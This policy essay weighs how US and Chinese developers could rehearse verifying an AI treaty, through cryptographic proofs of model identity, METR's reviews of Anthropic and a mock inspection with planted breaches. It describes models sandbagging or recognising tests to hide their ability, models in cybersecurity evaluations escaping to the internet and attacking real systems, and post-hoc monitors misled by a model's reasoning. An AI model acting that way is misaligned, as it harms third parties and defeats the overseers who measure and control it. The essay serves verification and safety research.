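The problem has persisted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If the same is true of hacking, a set of tasks written into a treaty in 2031 could be too easy to be informative within a year or two.

Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by writing the test into the rule, so that a model violates the treaty if it scores above 5% with specified software and a specified number of attempts. Nobody could then argue that the test had missed a violation. But the host could legally keep a model that scores 4% on the official test, even if a skilled attacker could get it to score 8%.

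### Is it the same model?

A test covers only the copy of a model that inspectors are given. Developers keep other models for their own use, and these may be more capable. Anthropic's risk report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In July 2026, Model 2 was the company's most capable model overall by a small margin, and only Anthropic's own staff used it. Even a flawless test of Mythos 5 would not have shown whether Model 2 complied. Two versions sold under the same name can also differ if the company has trained one of them further.

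Inspectors need technical evidence that the copy they tested is the one in use. One option, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to use the security features inside AI chips to confirm that the code and weights in use are the same as those tested. Current chips may not be secure enough for this.

Another option is a cryptographic proof of the kind that Dong asks for. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released a prototype called FlashProve. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, the provider first commits to a model and can then prove that each reply came from it. Inspectors could use such a system in three steps:

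1. Before the test, the host gives them a commitment, a file computed from the weights that would not match a different model.
2. The host supplies a proof with each test reply, and the inspectors check it against the commitment.
3. After release, the inspectors pick replies to customers at random and ask for proofs against the same commitment.

If all the proofs pass, the same weights very probably produced the test results and nearly all of the public replies.

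Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, so inspectors could check 400 short replies in under two hours. Producing a proof takes much more computation, about 72 times as much as an ordinary reply. That is too much for a host to prove every reply, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to its total computation.

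Hacking tests would be harder to prove because the attempts are so long. Agents in the institutes' third joint exercise could use up to 2.5 million tokens on a task. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, so proving an attempt of that length would take more than six hours, even if FlashProve did not slow down on longer attempts. The software also needs more checking, because Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. Since the code is public, American and Chinese engineers could at least examine it separately.

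A proof that the tested model and the public model have the same weights does not show that the model behaves the same way in both settings, because a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it. The proof also cannot reveal a model for which the host never made a commitment.

A treaty could still make identity evidence easier to enforce than a limit on ability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a host breaking the rules might refuse to cooperate, and that a treaty could define this refusal as a procedural violation. For example, if the host had to supply 50 proofs within a week and supplied none, inspectors could establish a breach without arguing about statistics, although they would need a way to recognise genuine equipment failures.

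### What could METR conclude with unusual access?

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outsider can learn much more from inside a company. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the company's risk report inadequate to support that conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR based its agreement on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results.

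In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the danger of models acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

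METR had much more access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff had nearly the same access as employees from October, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The company could still redact non-public information.

The results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

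METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. A treaty could deal with that by giving both governments the full version, but the evidence would still be ambiguous. Much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to put it together.

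METR could therefore challenge the company's account on an important point, which it probably could not have done as well from outside. But if crossing that threshold had broken a treaty, a finding of "plausible" would have justified a closer inspection and hardly a sanction. The finding also came almost four months after the date it described, by which time a host could have released or replaced the models.

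This case was hard because the speed of research is much vaguer than a success rate on fixed tasks. Anthropic had also written the threshold itself and updated it since its previous risk report. A treaty with a numerical limit would leave less room for interpretation, but inspectors would again face the problems of weak tests and test recognition.

### Is it worth practising an unreliable method?

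Supporters of joint testing can reply that these weaknesses are a reason to start now. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, pilot programmes and deliberate attacks on proposed methods will help determine whether states that want verification have a few untried options or many tested ones. Dong wants verification to be a continuous process, and the two countries would need a long time to design one.

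The reply is convincing for sampling and model identity, because mistakes in these areas show up during an exercise and people can learn from them. Testers who had argued over how to count related tasks would know to agree on a method the next time. Engineers who tried to link a tested model to a deployed one would find out which records were missing.

A team that clears a model usually never finds out whether the model recognized the test or understated its ability. The team could clear twenty models and become better at running the procedure and more confident in its judgments without becoming more accurate.

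The error could be large. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's model has an 8% success rate and an 80% chance that the rate is 3%. Its inspectors run the 400 trials and find no breach. If they assume the trials are independent, they will now put the chance of a violation at about 0.3%. But if half of all violating models would recognise the test and lower their success rate to 3% during it, the correct figure is about 11%. Even after years of smooth exercises, the government would have no reason to notice the difference, and it might cut back on slower checks that could have caught the violation.

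Long experience with a flawed method can also lead to false accusations, as it probably did with the Soviet nuclear tests. Correcting the American formula required independent information about the Soviet test site and the true size of some explosions, because more measurements of the same kind would not have fixed it.

Practice doesn't have to make people overconfident, though. METR has tested advanced models for years, and in 2026 it repeatedly published what it could not establish, including its failure to set an upper limit on Mythos 5. That may be partly because a non-profit evaluator's reputation depends on admitting the limits of its findings. Inspectors working for a government that wants a yes or a no would face more pressure to leave those limits out.

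## What would a joint test need to include to rehearse verification?

Testers who clear a real model rarely find out whether they were right. In an exercise, organisers can plant breaches by secretly making some of the models break the rule, and then compare the testers' findings with the truth.

### Why somebody has to cheat

The United States rehearsed verification with nuclear weapons in 1967. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how military officers acted as inspectors while government plants dismantled 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. The inspectors worked at four levels of access.

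| What inspectors could use | Fakes caught | Real weapons wrongly called fake | Classified facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view of the weapon's outside | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| Also a look through access doors, and a Geiger counter | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Also more advanced radiation detectors | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| Also X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 112 |

Without fake weapons, the exercise would have looked like a success, because even the teams with the least access accepted 85% of the real ones. A team that accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%. Inspectors did worse in the laboratories, where technicians tampered with 187 of the 504 analyses of nuclear material. The inspectors caught seven of these, mostly because equipment failed or a technician made a mistake. Three experienced laboratory scientists, who inspected last, caught none.

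The organisers designed the fakes to pass as real at particular levels of access, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well a real cheat would do. But they show how much an exercise can miss if nobody is allowed to cheat.

A joint test needs rounds without a breach as much as rounds with one, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by accusing everyone. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers examined five AI models. Two were hiding some of their ability, and three had harmless odd habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the testers had caught one of the two and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

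The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely tests laboratories by sending them a mix of clean samples and samples that another laboratory has secretly spiked. In the round that OPCW (2026) reported in March, one American, two Chinese and two Russian laboratories each found all seven planted chemicals. The OPCW published every regular participant's grade by name. Rival states therefore already accept blind tests and public grades, though these tests don't put the laboratories' own secrets at risk.

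Such tests can also reveal a weakness that many teams share. In the round covered by OPCW (2025), 16 of the 23 laboratories that reported on time missed the same chemical.

### Writing the rule and assigning the roles

In this hypothetical exercise, an American and a Chinese developer inspect each other. Each hosts 12 rounds and inspects 12, with the two series running in parallel at one round a week. Each round lasts at most five working days. A referee plants a breach in six of the 12 rounds each developer hosts and doesn't tell the inspectors how many rounds contain one.

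The companies begin by writing a mock rule: nobody may serve customers a model that completes more than 5% of an agreed set of break-in tasks. They turn it into three checkable claims:

- The host's list of the models it serves is complete.
- The copy under test is the one that customers get.
- That copy succeeds at no more than 20 of 400 different tasks.

The "customers" are simulated users on a small practice cluster, so neither company has to open a real data centre.

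Drafting the rule rehearses the work of treaty negotiators, and the most likely failure is vague wording. For example, the rule has to specify whether finding a password without using it counts as a break-in. To find such gaps, both teams separately grade the same 50 recorded attempts before the first round. If they disagree about five, that is 10% of attempts, twice the limit in the rule, so the choice of grader could decide a finding.

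Each company supplies separate teams of four inspectors and four hosts. Eight people from a neutral institute referee. Some plant the breaches and others judge the findings, and the two groups don't discuss the rounds with each other. The OPCW divides the work similarly. In the 2026 round, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the results.

The planting team chooses from four kinds of breach.

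| Planted breach | What the host does | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Open violation | Submits and serves a model with an 8% success rate | The test score |
| Swap | Submits a 3% model but serves the 8% one | Proofs or replies that don't match |
| Hidden ability | Submits and serves an 8% model trained to score 3% in tests | Retraining the model, or odd patterns in its results |
| Undeclared model | Serves an extra model that is missing from the list | Server records, staff interviews |

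Only two people on the host team know about the breach, and they may lie to hide it. Inspectors might guess correctly because somebody looked nervous, so an accusation earns credit only if it identifies the kind of breach and the evidence for it. The 1967 exercise had a similar rule for tampering in the laboratories.

Two officials from each government observe the test. They sit with the referee and see the full findings, but they don't enter the companies' rooms. Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum for the two governments in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, and officials assigned to it would be natural observers. Their presence could make the hosts more guarded. The referee could check this by having the observers skip a few rounds and comparing how often hosts refuse requests with and without them.

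### Access, secrets and the right model

The hosts need secrets to protect, but neither company will risk real ones just for practice. The referee therefore invents 20 secrets for each host, such as a false code name for the next model or a false figure for the size of its training data, and hides them in the host's files and logs. The hosts practise managed access by deciding what to conceal and what to show.

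At the end of the test, the inspectors write down everything they learned about the host. The referee also needs its own observers, because inspectors may not realise what they have seen. In 1967, inspectors recorded only 56% of the classified information the plants exposed to them, and specialists had to identify the rest.

Inspectors' access to the model should vary between rounds. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes government-led exercises in which experts attack AI companies' systems. The experts start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages in later rounds. In a joint test, inspectors would be able to retrain the model on a sealed machine in the early rounds but would have only a user account in the later ones. If they catch hidden abilities only in the early rounds, negotiators will know to ask for more than user access.

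The test software is a risk for both sides. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could add a backdoor, a hidden means of access, to jointly built infrastructure. Each company should be able to read all the code before it runs, but not the test questions.

To confirm which model they are testing, the inspectors get a cryptographic commitment from the host and check replies to the simulated customers against it. An honest host could fail this check if, for example, its engineers fixed a bug and forgot to update the commitment. The referee will recognise this as an accident because it planted no violation that week. If the inspectors allege a breach, the exercise will have shown that the procedure needs a way to handle innocent updates.

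Who controls the machines may matter as much as the proof. After inspectors missed so much tampering in 1967, the agency recommended analysing samples only in a laboratory that the inspectors completely controlled. The host's servers resemble the laboratories where that tampering was missed, so at least some rounds should run on equipment that the inspectors supplied.

### Testing, objecting and reaching a finding

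The inspectors have three days to run the 400 tasks, check the proofs and go through the server records. They practise working to a deadline, and must report what they have if they run out of time. The OPCW gives a failing grade to a laboratory that reports late.

On the fourth day, the host can contest the results. The referee changes a few of the inspectors' grades without telling them, so that some objections will be valid. A good host will find these errors, and good inspectors will accept the corrections without conceding everything else. If a host objects to every grade, the referee's record will show that most of its objections were rejected. One day is short compared with the two weeks OPCW laboratories get to comment on their results, but it is enough for a narrow dispute about particular tasks.

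On the fifth day, the inspectors report "breach", "no breach found" or "not enough evidence", and give the probability that the host broke the rule. They can choose "not enough evidence" only twice in 12 rounds, because an overly cautious team would otherwise choose it every week. Each observer then writes a page of advice to an imaginary minister. If the inspectors put the chance of a breach at 60% and an observer advises sanctions, the inspectors and the observer need to agree on what their words mean before a real case arises.

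After the last round, the referee reveals what it planted and publishes the scores, including the failures. The companies must agree to this before they start, because a company that has just missed five of six breaches will find reasons to delay publication. The referee could withhold the details of a trick that still works, but should state that it worked. An OPCW laboratory that makes an error has to explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter the next test. The two companies could adopt the same rule and repeat the exercise every year with new staff.

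The full version takes a lot of labor. The 24 participants would spend about six person-years on the rounds, not counting preparation. The 1967 exercise took about 43 person-years.

### Scoring two teams

Suppose the two inspection teams get the results below. All the numbers are invented, including the points.

| Measure | Cautious team | Suspicious team | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted breaches found | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | +10 each |
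| False accusations | 1 in 6 clean rounds | 4 in 6 clean rounds | −15 each |
| Invented secrets exposed | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | −2 each |
| Days taken | 44 of 60 | 60 of 60 | −0.25 each |
| Disputes left open | 1 | 3 | −5 each |
| **Total** | **3** | **−46** | |

A team that stayed at home and reported "no breach found" every week would score 0, only three points behind the cautious team. If the referee had planted nothing, staying at home would have earned the highest possible score.

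The teams' ranking depends on how many points each result earns, and the suspicious team would win if finding a breach were worth 35 points or more. The governments should therefore help set the points before the exercise, and the referee should publish each measure separately. The OPCW is strict about false accusations and fails any laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there, as three did in the round reported by OPCW (2022).

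Six breaches are too few to measure a team's skill. If a team finds four of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. The referee would need to plant around 85 breaches to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. A single exercise is much better at exposing a weakness the teams share, for example when neither catches a swap.

The high share of cheating also makes the inspectors' accusations look more reliable than they would be if cheating were rare. The cautious team was right in four of its five accusations, but if one real model in 20 broke the rule, a team with the same error rates would be right in only about 17%. Later exercises should include long runs of clean rounds, so that inspectors don't learn to expect a breach every other week.

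### Keeping the models inside the test

With their usual safeguards off, the models in this exercise would attack practice networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how such tests can go wrong. In July the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left them online.

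One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

A similar incident in a joint test between the United States and China could be far more serious. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would have to work out whether the test had gone wrong or someone had used it as cover for an attack.

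Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives rules for outside testers that the exercise could adopt:

- Cut the test network off from the internet, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
- Make sure that every task has a solution, because a model that gets stuck may look for targets elsewhere.
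- Tell the model what it must not touch, as an instruction and not as a description of the network.
- Watch each run live, and end it if the model goes outside the agreed limits.

Because tasks must be solvable, the referee plants wrong grades rather than impossible tasks. The referee also must not plant anything that weakens the barrier around the test. Either company should be able to stop a run immediately, without justifying it first.

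The automatic cut-off should depend on network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read the reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the model's surroundings as simulated. The company's newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but an exercise between rivals shouldn't depend on a monitor that only one of them controls.

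These precautions make it easier for a model to recognise the test, so the scores will be less realistic, but less realistic scores are better than a real break-in.

The observers could also rehearse an emergency. The referee would announce a mock escape once, without warning, and time how long the news takes to reach the right officials in both capitals through the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September. A two-day delay would show that the channel needs improvement.

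### What would the law and the companies block?

The full version of the test would need the US government's permission under export rules like those that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated an AI model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this approach as novel. A sealed machine that gave Chinese inspectors only verdicts might make permission easier to get, but using it might still count as access to the model.

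Competition law is more likely to delay a joint test than to forbid it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Employees of leading developers often cite their own lawyers' worries as a central reason for the lack of cooperation, according to Just Security. US agencies withdrew their guidance on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by sending detailed results only to the referee and making no promises to each other about prices or releases.

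Secrecy would be the hardest obstacle to planting a hidden ability, because someone has to retrain the host's own model. The company is unlikely to give a neutral team access to the weights of its best model, so its own staff would have to do the retraining under the referee's supervision. The company might also refuse to build a deliberately deceptive version of a valuable product, or offer an old model instead. An old model would be good enough for practising most of the steps.

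### A smaller version with open models

Two companies could avoid most of these problems by using a model that anyone can download. Taylor and colleagues built their test models from one, Meta's Llama 3.3. Export rules would probably also be less of an obstacle. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open ones. That rule is no longer in force, so lawyers would still have to check whether current rules cover the model, the test software or the engineers' advice.

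Each company makes five versions of the same open model, and the referee secretly decides which of them break the rule. Inspectors could download the original and compare it with each version, so the company retrains all five, including the ones that follow the rule. Mathematics puzzles replace the hacking tasks, much as cobalt stood in for plutonium in the British-Norwegian exercise. This makes it much less likely that a model will escape, though the machines should still stay offline.

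Four inspectors from each company spend a week on the other's five versions, the same 160 person-hours the testers had in the sandbagging game. In that time they also have to check a commitment, look for a swap, protect or discover invented secrets, and answer objections. If they do as badly as those testers, they will classify only one of the five versions correctly. Retraining the models might help a little, because the same testers classified two of the five correctly in a second phase that allowed it.

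The companies would learn little about guarding a valuable model or working inside a real data centre, and nobody would lose much by failing. The inspectors would also work with weaker models than a treaty would probably cover. But the exercise would need only about 20 people, including the referee's team, for a few weeks. Because the models, puzzles and secrets would be harmless, the companies could publish everything afterwards. Other developers or government institutes could then run the same exercise and compare their scores.

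## Would other preparation serve better?

The small exercise with open models would take about 20 people a few weeks. Those people could instead build monitoring equipment, compare incident reports with Chinese officials, or help a government institute run the tests. The best choice depends on what a treaty would limit. For a cap on training, monitoring equipment for data centres would help much more than a model test, which gives inspectors no practice at checking whether a cap is being followed. For a ban on a dangerous ability, a joint test run by governments would probably be more useful than one run by companies, provided the governments agreed to hold it.

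### Building the equipment and attacking it

Engineers can start work on verification hardware without permission from Beijing or access to a rival's model, and much of that hardware doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Most of the ready ones help with monitoring or administration. Those that treaty inspectors would need most, such as meters inside chips and proofs of how a company trained a model, are still in research and development.

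Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In its public account, Amodo names no outside team that will attack the system. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the firm's head, Tom Milton, suggests that the UK AI Security Institute could do so by trying to disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model. That would be a good test, because a state hiding a training run would do the same. Milton admits to "talking our own book" in asking the British government to back this work.

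Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that the startup has arranged at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100 chips each. Lucid builds and repairs the system. The institute plans and carries out the attacks, which include forged identity checks, false power readings and physical tampering, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. Before testing starts, the two sides agree on rules for publishing results, including negative ones.

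The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. One target is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. Meeting it would be useful progress, but that margin is too wide for a large site. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 1,000 hours, 10% is a million chip-hours, enough to hide a training run well over the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored. Lucid calls the project "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

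Lucid has not yet published any results. It too has an interest in the field, but its arrangement gives it little control over bad news, so its results should be more informative than a company's account of its own pilot.

A small amount of money might make a large difference. Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on this full time, and that total spending so far is below £15 million. Someone seeking funding has a reason to describe a field as neglected, but this field would still be tiny even if the estimate were several times too low.

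Hardware trials leave out most of the human side of an inspection. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise in which the monitoring team did not expect to explain why it wanted to authenticate a piece of equipment a certain way. The host team expected an equal say, partly because a botched check could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The two teams were soon in conflict. Rehearsing with people on both sides exposed this problem, which a better detector would not have prevented.

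AI inspectors would have similar arguments. If a record doesn't match its cryptographic commitment, the cause might be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Cankaya concludes that engineers must test the system to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and that the two sides must agree on how to investigate an alarm until they can attribute it to error or malice. Engineers can do the testing alone, but agreeing on how to investigate requires a counterpart, and there may not be one yet. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley who found that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI treaty verification. They also could not agree on how much finished tools would change political leaders' decisions.

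### The July 2026 statement

Many people at AI developers want such tools. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

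The statement's signatories asked for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed, according to a count relayed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories were a minority, but an unusually senior one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording was far too soft about the danger.

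The signatures matter because some of these people run the companies that would host inspectors. But the statement commits them to nothing and doesn't favour hardware, joint tests or any other method. OpenAI and Anthropic also failed that year to sign a modest contract to test each other's models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had talked with the White House about building the verification tools. The administration has been unenthusiastic about using them. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that on 8 September Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Verification is supposed to address that worry, so his remark could also be an argument for funding it.

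### Should the two countries avoid technical subjects?

RAND's 2025 commentary advises the United States to do so, at least as the safer bet. Its authors would have American and Chinese experts discuss risk management, incident reporting, red lines and how to run a safety institute. They worry that safety techniques can also make a rival's AI more capable, and they describe several ways this could happen:

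- Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, and the same method can train it to follow a government's ideology.
- A test of hacking ability can become training material for hacking.
- Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips.
- A more reliable model is more likely to end up in a weapon or a power grid, where its remaining faults do more damage.

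RAND analysts accept the obvious reply that Chinese researchers will discover most of this anyway, but think that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. They also think Americans could learn from China, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

The concern about hacking tests applies directly to cross-testing, because a test tied to a red line would most likely consist of hacking tasks. It is less convincing as an objection to all technical work, since Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and shared protocols fairly suitable for cooperation between rivals. They also point out that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, so governments that avoided technical subjects would be more cautious than their own academics.

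Non-technical exchange gives no practice at examining a model, but it could rehearse how two governments handle an ambiguous event. Godek and Elmgren base their proposed dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. Participants would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Reviewing a real incident together would force each side to decide, with real stakes, how much of the other's explanation to believe. Joint tests of AI models have given people hardly any practice at that.

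The governments have already taken up part of this idea. The United States proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, shortly before the Washington summit where both sides committed to one. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. But each government would decide which of its own incidents to report, so an absence of reports could mean either that no incidents had occurred or that a government had withheld them.

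### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the United States and China can currently agree on binding, enforceable limits. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons and that the two keep in touch about how to do so, treating a binding agreement as a bonus.

Unlike the RAND researchers, Sheehan would share some technical methods, including ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or escape human control. Sheehan's rule is to share methods that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have it. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody has a scale for measuring safety that way. The cases that matter here are also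 difficult, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it.

The other aim is awareness of each other's safeguards. If American officials know nothing about China's, they will assume there are none and race harder, and Chinese officials will do the same. Sheehan does not expect either side to believe the other when it says it takes some risk "very seriously". But experts who question each other for a few hours can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That knowledge helps each government predict what the other will do.

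As preparation for verification, this approach trains people to judge competence, not compliance. A delegation could understand a risk perfectly and still represent a government with a secret programme. Sheehan admits that the approach may prove insufficient. Its great advantage is that it would be useful even without a treaty. If the chance of an agreement within ten years is 30%, as in the invented example at the start, anything useful only under a treaty has a 70% chance of being wasted over that period.

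Sheehan also warns against loosening export controls on chips in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the September proposal left those controls out.

### Putting governments in charge

Treaty inspectors usually work for one of the parties. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms control agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. In agreements among more countries, the parties did so 53% of the time, and bodies set up by the treaty or other outsiders did the rest. The study recommends that governments oversee AI laboratories directly under near-term AI agreements. If an American-Chinese agreement followed this pattern, safety tests between companies would prepare their staff to host inspections, but most of the people who practiced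 inspecting would not be the ones inspecting under the agreement.

Institutes could run the exercises without shutting companies out. The security startup Gray Swan held a public contest to attack AI agents, with a prize pool of $171,800. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it, the American institute was a co-judge, and the British institute reviewed every appeal over whether an attack had worked. The British staff therefore got some practice at ruling on disputed results, though only prizes depended on their rulings.

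Government control also carries the risk that results will be withheld. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise for the US standards agency in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. The agency did not publish the results, reportedly because of political pressure. It does sometimes publish such work, as with CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which reports on a contest with Gray Swan and British partners. But officials can stop an institute from publishing more easily than they can stop two companies and a referee in another country.

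China has not taken part in the institutes' exercises so far, but there are hints that it is interested. The Center for American Progress refers to a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm, and wants a working group to find out what China means by it. If China meant tests by officials on both sides, those would be a much better rehearsal than anything two companies could arrange.

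### Comparing the five

| Option | What people practise | What they disclose | Who learns | Use if no treaty comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-testing | Testing a rival's model, hosting a rival, disputing scores | Test methods, a model's weaknesses, possibly trade secrets | Company staff in both countries | High: developers can fix what the tests find |
| Hardware trials | Checking what chips do, defeating the checks | Designs and flaws of the equipment | Engineers and the host institute, so far without China | Moderate: customers could check which model serves them |
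| Non-technical exchange | Agreeing definitions, sending warnings, reviewing incidents | How each side manages risk | Mostly officials | High: a warning could calm a crisis |
| Safety in parallel | Explaining safeguards, judging the other side's competence | Selected test methods | Officials and researchers | High: it assumes no treaty |
| Government-run tests | Testing, refereeing, perhaps classified work | Much the same as cross-testing, but to a state | Likely future inspectors | High if developers get the results |

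Only the hardware trials include practice in the checks that would catch undeclared work in a known data centre. None of the five would help anyone learn to find a hidden data centre. Governments would have to prepare for that through their intelligence agencies, which are unlikely to practise together.

### What harm could cross-testing do?

A cross-test could help the weaker developer more than the stronger one. Suppose each company gives the other 400 break-in tasks. The weaker company gets a training set, while the stronger one already has better tasks. Bucknall and colleagues treat this relative gain as a separate risk from a general advance in dangerous abilities, because a government might accept the general advance but not a change in its lead. The companies can reduce this risk by running the tasks on the testers' sealed machine and returning only scores.

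The host also learns how inspectors work. Cankaya notes that a state can build a replica of the inspectors' set-up and secretly test attacks on it. Suppose inspectors would catch any one method of cheating 80% of the time. A host that can try ten unrelated methods on a perfect replica has an 89% chance of finding at least one that escapes detection, which is all it needs. A careful record of a friendly cross-test in 2026 would give the host a good start on building such a replica.

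Inspectors can protect themselves by relying more on random selection than on secrecy. Random checks of a training record still work when the host knows the method, but a host that knows the style of the test questions can train a model to recognise them. Cross-testing is therefore riskier for tests of behaviour than for checks on model identity. Lucid's plan to publish its attack methods would also help a future violator, but it lets everyone else repair the faults first. If two companies kept their results private, the host would still learn how the tests work, but other developers could not use the results to make repairs.

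Cross-testing could also become a substitute for rules, because a government that didn't want a treaty could point to an exchange between companies as proof that it didn't need one. According to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress, the United States raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center called this insufficient after that summer's break-ins by companies' own models.

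It is unclear how often voluntary cooperation replaces binding rules. Some legislators want both. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the developers to agree among themselves on how to pace their work. But these legislators had already passed binding rules, so they had less reason to fear that a voluntary scheme would replace them. Companies that test each other's models could reduce this risk by saying publicly what they did not check and by giving the full results to officials who might write rules later.

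### Which could go together?

Most of these options need different people, so they compete less than they seem to. Officials can run an incident channel while engineers attack a network tap. Hardware engineers are in short supply, however. The full 12-week exercise described earlier would need 24 people, more than Milton's estimate of how many engineers work full time on verification equipment. A cross-test should borrow one or two of these engineers and fill its other places with model testers.

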